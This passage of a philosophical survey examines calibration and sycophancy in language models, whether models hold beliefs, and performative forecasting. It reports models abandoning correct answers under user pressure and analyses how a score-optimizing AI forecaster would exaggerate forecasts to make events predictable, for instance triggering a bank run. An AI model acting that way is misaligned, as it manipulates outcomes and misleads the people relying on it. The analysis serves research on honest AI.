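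On the "unknowable" questions, the better models usually gave their confidence as 25 per cent, as if they were guessing blindly, but their answers were right far more often than that. Relevant background information may have affected their choice of answer without affecting their stated confidence, or the questions may have contained clues.

Calibration also depends heavily on the questions. Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions. Scale AI, one of its makers, uses each model's stated confidence to calculate a calibration error. According to an online encyclopedia entry, *Humanity's Last Exam*, which credits its figures to Scale AI, Claude Opus 4.6 had an error of 46 percentage points in February 2026. It answered about a third of the questions correctly, so it was presumably overconfident, although it was underconfident in ConfidenceBench. Some of the error may come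 from the benchmark, since FutureHouse, an outside group, suggested in 2025 that around 30 per cent of the official answers to the benchmark's text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong.

In a more recent study, *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in August 2026. They asked it to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that, by its own estimate, it had at least an even chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. The model then tried to settle them. Thirteen were unsuitable, for instance because someone had already solved them. It settled nine of the other 87, which is impressive for problems that no one had solved before, but its average stated probability of 0.617 implied about 54 solutions.

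| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated probability | Fraction settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 0.048 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 0.053 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 0.176 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 0.375 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 |

The mean Brier penalty was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 0.5 would have received. If we treat each band as a group, the uncertainty is about 0.09, the resolution 0.01 and the miscalibration 0.27, so exaggerated confidence accounts for about three-quarters of the penalty.

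The probabilities were still informative. About 71 per cent of the time, a problem that the model settled had a higher stated probability than one it failed to settle. Someone with limited computing power would have done well to start with the problems given the highest probabilities. The model settled 4 of the 17 problems with a probability of at least 0.75, compared with 5 of the remaining 70.

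The study probably exaggerates how overconfident the model is in general, because the model chose the problems itself. Anyone who picks the most promising items from a long list will include some only because she overestimated them. But selection is unlikely to explain a gap this large. Khaitan and colleagues found that when the model found a plausible way to reduce a problem to a simpler one, it repeatedly and wrongly treated this as a full proof.

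*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge that Artificial Analysis launched in October 2026, also provides evidence about abstention in current models. It adds one point for a correct answer, subtracts one for an incorrect answer, and gives none if the model declines to answer. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67 out of 100. It answers 79 per cent of the questions correctly, so it must answer about 12 per cent incorrectly. This means that when it does not know the answer, it gives a wrong one more than half the time. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon gives a wrong answer in only 4 per cent of such cases.

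This does not prove that Fable is overconfident. With a penalty of 1, answering raises a model's expected score whenever its chance of being right is above a half, so a model that follows this rule will make a fair number of mistakes. A low rate of wrong answers is not always impressive either. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate, 8 per cent, but it is a tiny model that may decline to answer most questions.

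Finally, some researchers have looked for confidence inside the models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models trained to follow instructions state close to the maximum confidence more than 90 per cent of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Such models may still contain information about whether their answers are right. Researchers can look for it in a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it produces as it processes a question, by searching for patterns that go with correct answers. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports one pattern that predicts quite accurately whether an answer is right, and a separate, almost unrelated pattern that goes with the confidence the model states. Adjusting the second to agree with the first greatly improved the stated confidence. At least part of the problem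 in these models seems to be that their stated confidence does not reflect the information they contain about their own accuracy.

### Changing an answer without new evidence

In most calibration tests, a model answers each question once. But users often argue with chatbots, and many models change their answers in response. Researchers call this sycophancy, a term that also covers flattery and agreement with a user's opinions. Sycophancy bears most directly on evidence when a model changes its answer under social pressure even though the user has offered no new reason to do so.

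A model can remain calibrated while changing its answers without evidence. Suppose it answers 100 yes-or-no questions, each with 90 per cent confidence, and gets 90 right. A user replies to each answer with "Are you sure?", and the model switches half of its answers at random and lowers its confidence to 50 per cent on all of them. It now has 50 right answers, made up of 45 that were right before and 5 that were wrong. The model is still calibrated, but its Brier penalty has risen from 0.09 to 0.25, and it learned nothing that supported the change.

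Real models do often change their answers in this situation. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment in which simply asking "are you sure?" reversed 46 per cent of answers, averaged over ten models and seven tasks. The question is some evidence of a mistake, since people tend to ask it when they suspect one. But they also ask it out of curiosity, and it doesn't indicate what the mistake might be.

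Researchers often distinguish two kinds of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) calls sycophancy "regressive" when a model abandons a correct answer for an incorrect one, and "progressive" when it does the reverse. The distinction is about accuracy. A model that moves to the right answer only because a user insisted on it has become more accurate, but it has responded to evidence no better than one that moves to the wrong answer for the same reason.

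*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) reports tests of models that process images as well as text. On average, the models adopted a wrong answer 58 per cent of the time when a user simply asserted it, 45 per cent when the user attributed it to an authority, and 40 per cent when the user said that other people agreed on it. If the models were weighing the user's remarks sensibly as testimony, we would expect the opposite order, because an expert's opinion or a consensus is normally better evidence than one person's unexplained assertion. When the user kept pressing over several turns, authority and consensus swapped places, but bare assertion remained the most effective.

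These percentages depend a good deal on how researchers set up the conversation. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* points out that each benchmark it surveys has its own fixed number of turns and script for the user, and that the user names an alternative answer in only some of them. Rates from different benchmarks are therefore hard to compare, and none is a general measure of how easily a model gives in to the user.

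Training can reduce sycophancy, but the size of the reduction depends on the kind of pressure. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) reports results for five models trained with a method that rewards resisting pressure. In one test, a user suggested a wrong answer along with the question, and training reduced the effect of the suggestion by 15 to 17 percentage points. In another, the user asked "Are you sure?" after the model had answered, and training reduced the rate at which models gave way by at most 4 points.

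## What evidence-responsiveness in artificial agents should rest on

Developers can make a model better calibrated or less sycophantic without deciding why it should follow the evidence. But the reason matters when they choose how it should behave in unfamiliar situations, such as when its forecast will affect the event it predicts. Philosophers developed their accounts of the norm for human believers, and some of these accounts apply to a language model only if it has beliefs.

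### Whether language models have beliefs

If evidence matters because belief aims at truth, the norm applies only to believers. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that language models are believers. Developers train models to predict tokens at every stage of training. On this view, any implicit beliefs a model had when completing "The capital of Australia is" would therefore be about statistical correlations between tokens, not about Australia.

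Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that the goal of training does not determine how a system achieves it. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, yet humans track the truth about some things because doing so helped them do that. A model might likewise track the truth because this helps it predict text.

Whether any model does so is an empirical question, and the usual ways of measuring belief do not answer it. An experimenter can pay a person according to her Brier score, and if she wants the money, she does best by stating her real credence. A model cannot receive the payment, and it is unclear whether it would care about money. But researchers can examine everything that happens inside a model, so Herrmann and Levinstein suggest looking there for a representation of truth. This would be a mechanism that marks sentences as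 true or false, or as more or less probable, and helps to determine what the model outputs. They would call it belief-like to the extent that it meets four standards:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right about settled questions that the model should be able to answer.
- Coherence: it roughly obeys logic and the laws of probability, and rephrasing a sentence does not change it.
- Uniformity: researchers can read it in the same way whether the subject is cities or numbers.
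- Use: it guides the model's output.

Accuracy alone is too weak a test of whether a model represents truth. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes, small programs that read a model's activations, to distinguish true sentences from false ones. The probes were very accurate, but the sentences contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. The probes were evidently detecting something that coincided with truth only in the original sentences. Coherence alone is also too weak a test, because a representation of what most Westerners believe could be nearly as coherent as one of what is true.

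Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring that a model's beliefs be reasonable given its evidence, instead of accurate, and they grant that this might be more appealing philosophically. Developers control a model's training data and prompts, so they could act like the deceiving demon and give it very inaccurate beliefs that were still reasonable. Herrmann and Levinstein chose accuracy because it is easier to test and because true beliefs better explain a model's success. These reasons concern how to find a model's beliefs, and do not show that a model ought to have accurate beliefs rather than well-supported ones. Herrmann and Levinstein also accept that reasonableness may be the better test for a model trained on specially selected text.

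More recent evidence favours attributing beliefs to the most capable models. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) found it useful to describe these models as having beliefs. In general, the more capable a model was, the better they could predict its outputs from a belief they had inferred. In 2024, Herrmann and Levinstein had doubted that anyone could find stable beliefs from a model's behaviour alone, partly because models did little except produce text.

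It may still be unclear whose beliefs these are. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an account on which a model learns a range of characters in pretraining, and later training selects and refines one of them, the "Assistant", which has its own goals, beliefs and values. An actor who plays a flat-earther need not believe the Earth is flat. If a model can play many characters, we need a way to distinguish what it believes from what the character would say. The standards of uniformity and use might help. If the same internal representation of truth guided the model's output whichever character it was playing, that would be a reason to attribute the beliefs to the model.

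A model that meets all four standards might still not be a believer in the sense Horst's version of the account requires. He thinks competent believers respond to evidence whether or not they want to get the matter right. A model that abandons a correct answer because a user asks "Are you sure?" may lack this competence, or its output may change while its internal representation stays the same. In the second case, its fault would be closer to insincerity than to bad reasoning.

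### Standards that do not require beliefs

We could base a standard of evidence-responsiveness for language models on what their users need. People consult these models about medicines and contracts, and they will usually do better if the answers reflect the evidence. This explanation works even if sceptics are right that language models have no beliefs. A barometer has no beliefs, but one that showed whatever weather its owner hoped for would be faulty, because the owner needs to know whether to take an umbrella.

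The view that artificial agents should follow the evidence because people need them to has the same weakness as the view that epistemic norms serve communities, because people sometimes need or want something else. A lonely user might prefer a chatbot that agrees with everything he says, and a company might make more money by supplying one. We could reply that the user's considered interests matter more than his wishes, and that other people may rely on what he learns. This reply is plausible in most cases, but it makes the standard depend on what is good for people and treats accuracy only as a means to that.

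Gélineau's account of good functioning, which appeals to a mechanism's history, also does not depend on anyone's current wishes, but it gives surprising results for language models. Mechanisms survive pretraining because they predicted text, so a model that gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.3 after "The capital of Australia is" may be functioning perfectly. Developers then commonly train models on users' ratings, which Herrmann and Levinstein say makes the models better at "telling users what they want to hear". If certain mechanisms exist for that reason, their function may be to give in to mistaken users.

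A defender could say that a model's function depends on what its designers intended, so sycophancy is a malfunction. That is reasonable for an artefact, but it bases function on the designers' intentions instead of the mechanism's history. Training that rewards correct answers and penalises misplaced confidence would bring that history closer to what the designers intended.

### The same reason, different rules

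People use many rules to help them follow their evidence. A researcher who hopes her drug works asks a colleague to check the analysis, because she knows hope can distort her judgement. Someone with a poor memory writes things down and avoids reopening questions he settled carefully last year. These rules compensate for human weaknesses, so an agent with different weaknesses would need different rules.

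Suppose a researcher's evidence supports a credence of 0.6 that her drug works, but wishful thinking tends to raise her credence to 0.8. A rule of subtracting 0.2 when she hopes that something is true returns her to the 0.6 that her evidence supports. An agent with no tendency towards wishful thinking would start at 0.6, so the same rule would move it to 0.4, away from what its evidence supports. Its expected Brier penalty, calculated with the probability the evidence supports, would rise from 0.24 to 0.28.

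*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude language models, lists several ways in which Claude's situation differs from a human employee's. Claude often has little context, and it cannot always check what people tell it, take time to reflect or consult colleagues. People may try to deceive it, and it may repeat an error across many conversations.

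Askell and colleagues use these differences to argue for caution in acting, but some of them also suggest rules for belief. A model that many people try to deceive should give a stranger's unsupported claim less weight than a person might give a friend's. If a user merely repeats an objection, the model could work through the question again without the user's remarks and compare the answers. By contrast, the repetition of errors across conversations makes mistakes more harmful, which is a reason to check more carefully before answering or acting, but it does not change how probable a claim is given the evidence.

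The main accounts all allow for such differences, but they disagree about when the reason for following the evidence would itself cease to apply. The following comparison extends them to artificial agents, which most of their defenders did not discuss:

| Why evidence matters | What an agent with other limits would need | When the reason would not apply |
|---|---|---|
| The norm is bedrock | Other ways of gathering and weighing evidence | If the agent has no beliefs |
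| Belief aims at truth | Other safeguards against error | If the agent has no beliefs |
| Following the evidence produces accuracy | Whichever methods make that agent most accurate | When going against the evidence would produce more accuracy |
| Following the evidence respects accuracy | Other safeguards against disregarding the truth | If the agent is incapable of respect |
| Users or communities need reliable information | Whatever makes it a reliable source for them | If they need something else more |
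| The agent's mechanisms exist because they produced true beliefs | Whatever keeps those mechanisms working | If they exist for some other reason |

The difference matters most for promotion. Singer's case for following the evidence as a habit rests partly on people being bad at working out which beliefs would have the best effects. An agent that could predict these effects quickly and reliably would have less need for the habit, and might do better by Singer's standard if it departed from the evidence whenever this led to more true beliefs. A reliabilist could avoid this result by counting only the beliefs that a process directly produces. But if following the evidence is justified entirely by its results, an agent's greater ability to predict those results can weaken the norm.

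If respecting accuracy consists in complying with the evidence, an agent that is better at predicting the effects of its beliefs has no more reason than anyone else to disregard the evidence. The same is true if the norm to believe according to the evidence is fundamental or comes from the aim of belief. This is an advantage of these accounts for anyone who wants a highly capable system to remain responsive to evidence, but it is not a reason to think they are correct.

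### Forecasts that affect what they predict

Suppose that many people act on an AI system's forecasts. If the system gives an event a probability of 0.5, the event becomes 50 per cent likely, and if it gives 0.9, 90 per cent likely. A system that made either forecast in many such cases would be perfectly calibrated. But its expected Brier penalty would be 0.25 for the forecast of 0.5 and only 0.09 for the forecast of 0.9. A system optimizing for the best score would forecast 0.9 and so make the event more likely.

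The situation resembles Greaves's example of the man whose chance of leaping a chasm equals his confidence that he will succeed. Researchers call forecasts that influence the event they predict "performative". The usual argument for strictly proper scoring rules does not cover them, because it assumes that the forecaster cannot influence the event. According to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956.

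Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, showed that strictly proper rules can reward forecasters for manipulating the world, and constructed a simple class of rules that avoids the problem in a model with two outcomes. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, studied the problem more generally. They call a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster believes once she has made it. In their example, a newspaper publishes an AI system's forecast of whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the forecast is *p*, the probability of a run becomes

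$$f(p)=p-\tfrac{3}{2}(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9).$$

Only forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are honest, because only these make the probability of a run equal to the forecast. We can use the formula to calculate the expected Brier penalty for each of them, and for a forecast that a run is certain:

| Forecast of a run | Resulting probability of a run | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.090 |
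| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.240 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.090 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.054 |

The forecast that a run is certain has the lowest expected penalty of any forecast, even though it is slightly overconfident, because it makes the outcome so predictable. A system designed only to optimize its score would therefore exaggerate, and would probably cause the bank run. An honest forecast of 0.1 would have made a run only 10 per cent likely.

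Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, not just the Brier penalty in this example, there are situations in which only one forecast is honest and another has a better expected score. They also show that, under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect outcomes, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of 0 or 1. The errors can be substantial even when the forecaster has little influence. If raising a forecast by ten percentage points raises the probability of the event by only two, the forecast with the best Brier score can be wrong by as much as ten points.

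With two outcomes, we can make the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as we like by choosing the right scoring rule, if we know a limit on the forecaster's influence. But such a rule must penalise errors far more heavily at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues compare it to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to honesty in every situation. Even when a rule secures near-honesty, it favours some honest forecasts over others. In the bank example, it would favour 0.1 or 0.9 over 0.6.

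A different kind of training avoids this preference. The system starts with a forecast, and we treat the resulting probability of a run as fixed while we adjust the forecast to match it. We then find the probability that the new forecast would produce, and repeat until the two agree. In the bank example, a system that starts at 0.5 will settle at 0.1, and one that starts at 0.7 will settle at 0.9. Each ends with an honest forecast, and neither chose its forecast to make the world more predictable. But the starting point is a poor basis for determining whether a bank run is likely, and this training lets it do so.

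### What respect for accuracy permits

Someone who thinks accuracy is a good to be promoted has a reason to prefer the forecast of 0.9 to the one of 0.5. The implications of Sylvan's epistemic Kantianism are less clear, so we have to infer a verdict from his general claims.

The theory seems to forbid the system from forecasting that a bank run is certain, at least if the forecast expresses the system's own credence. Once the system has made that forecast, its evidence supports a credence of only 0.946. If it instead forecast a probability of 0.5 or 0.9, its evidence afterwards would support the same credence it had forecast.

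Sylvan also holds that respecting accuracy involves minimising expected inaccuracy relative to the evidence. If we include the effects of the forecast, respecting accuracy also favours 0.9, and his theory has no advantage over one that promotes accuracy. Considering each proposition separately, as Sylvan does in Emily's case, does not help, because this case involves only one. He could avoid the result by calculating expected inaccuracy as if the forecast had no effect on the probability of the event. Each honest forecast would then be the best relative to the probability it produces.

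This restriction makes sense if accuracy is something to respect, but it would be arbitrary if accuracy were a good to be promoted. An honest witness tries to describe accurately what happened, but she has no reason to make simpler things happen so that her testimony will contain fewer mistakes. Similarly, respect for accuracy gives a forecaster no reason to make the world easier to predict.

But respect for accuracy does not seem to forbid the forecast of 0.9 either. A system that makes this forecast, knowing that the event will then happen nine times in ten, does not disregard the truth or mislead anyone about the probability. If the event is a bank run, the forecast is objectionable because people will lose their savings. Respect for accuracy therefore leaves the choice among honest forecasts to other values, while the aim of promoting accuracy gives an epistemic reason to prefer the extreme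 forecasts, whatever harm they cause. An AI system whose forecasts influence events needs those other values as well as responsiveness to evidence.

### Whether training can produce respect

A developer who trains a model with the Brier penalty is promoting accuracy, but the model itself may not learn to aim at accuracy. It might learn to weigh evidence, to rely on some incidental feature of the questions, or to pursue a good score for its own sake. All three could earn the same rewards as long as the incidental feature remains reliable and the model's forecasts do not affect the events they predict.

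Two tests could help distinguish a model that responds to evidence from one that pursues a high accuracy score. Researchers could remove a document essential to answering a question, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the model's confidence falls. They could also give the model forecasting problems in which an exaggerated forecast would improve its score by changing the outcome. If the model still gave the probability its evidence supported, it would at least not be pursuing its score in the most obvious way.

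If a model passed such tests, we could fairly say that it complied with its evidence to some extent. On Sylvan's definition, compliance depends on what disposition someone has, not on where it came from. People also acquire their habits of thought partly from teachers who reward them for correct answers. So a model's having acquired its disposition through training is not a good reason to deny that it complies.

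It is hard to say whether a language model that follows its evidence also respects accuracy. For Sylvan, a justified belief manifests a way of valuing accuracy, and the claim that language models value things is more controversial than the claim that they have beliefs. He does not require any passion for the truth, which makes the condition easier to meet. But someone could still object that a system cannot respect anything unless it can recognise that the thing matters. If that is right, a model might follow its evidence perfectly without respecting accuracy, and respect could not explain why it should follow the evidence. Its users would still have good reason to want it to do so.

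### What developers ask of their models

AI developers have published norms about evidence and confidence to guide their models' conduct, not to settle what grounds those norms. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) asks its models to answer factual questions with evidence-based information from reliable sources, and not to change their position solely to agree with a user. It also asks them to express uncertainty when this would, or should, affect what the user does, and to take particular care when a mistake could do serious harm. By default, they should express uncertainty in ordinary language rather than percentages.

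OpenAI also ranks the possible responses to a question. A confident right answer is best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This is better than the common practice of giving a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance the same score. But the ranking alone does not determine when a model should hedge. Suppose we assign the five responses 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 points. A confident answer then has twice the expected score of a hedged one, so hedging is never the uniquely best choice. If we lower the score for a confident wrong answer to −4, which leaves the ranking unchanged, a model does best to give no answer when its probability of being right is below 0.5, to hedge between 0.5 and 0.75, and to answer confidently above 0.75.

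OpenAI's advice to consider the consequences for the user helps to fill this gap, and it fits the view that the standard comes from users' purposes. Users and developers can also explicitly override some of these norms, which fits the same view. The prohibition on lying, for example, is only a default, so a user can ask for invented statistics for a satirical article. The request changes what the model should say but not what the evidence supports, so these are mainly norms for communication.

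Askell and colleagues want Claude to have "calibrated uncertainty in claims based on evidence and sound reasoning", even when this conflicts with the position of an official scientific or government body. They also want it to avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. The words "based on evidence" matter because calibration alone does not require a forecaster to use her evidence.

Askell and colleagues treat calibration as part of honesty, and they give several reasons to be honest. Honesty is central to human ethics, people need to be able to trust increasingly capable AI systems, and society needs a healthy supply of information. Because Claude talks to so many people, a lie that seemed justified in one conversation could also damage trust in all the others. These reasons resemble the view that epistemic norms serve communities. But Askell and colleagues also say that honesty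 partly means continually tracking the truth and refusing to deceive oneself, which sounds more like respect for accuracy.

Anthropic's rules for Claude resemble respect for accuracy more than promotion of it. Anthropic wants honesty to function much like a "hard constraint", a rule that Claude should never break. Hard constraints restrict what Claude itself does and are not goals for it to promote. If honesty works the same way, Claude should not tell one lie to prevent several others. This does not show that the constraint rests on the value of accuracy, because a company could also adopt it to make its models predictable and trustworthy.

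In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and co-authors make a more radical proposal, a non-agentic "Scientist AI" designed not to act on the world at all. They hope it could, among other things, help researchers build more capable AI systems safely. To reduce the risk that it becomes an agent or influences the world in subtle ways, they suggest giving it a training objective that does not depend on its interactions with the world, or asking it only counterfactual questions.

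We could ask the system a counterfactual question, such as how likely a bank run would be if nobody saw the forecast. The system could not improve its score by frightening the bank's customers, so the aim of scoring well would no longer give it a reason to depart from the evidence. At least for this sort of influence, we would not have to find out whether the system respected accuracy or merely pursued it.

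However, publishing the answer may still change the outcome. Suppose the system correctly says that the probability of a run would be 0.3 if nobody saw a forecast, and a newspaper prints that number as its own forecast. By the formula for the bank, the probability of a run then falls to about 0.25. The system's answer to its question was accurate, but the newspaper's readers now have a slightly wrong forecast. To correct it, someone has to account for the effect of publication and choose among the forecasts they could then honestly publish, including one that would make a bank run 90 per cent likely.
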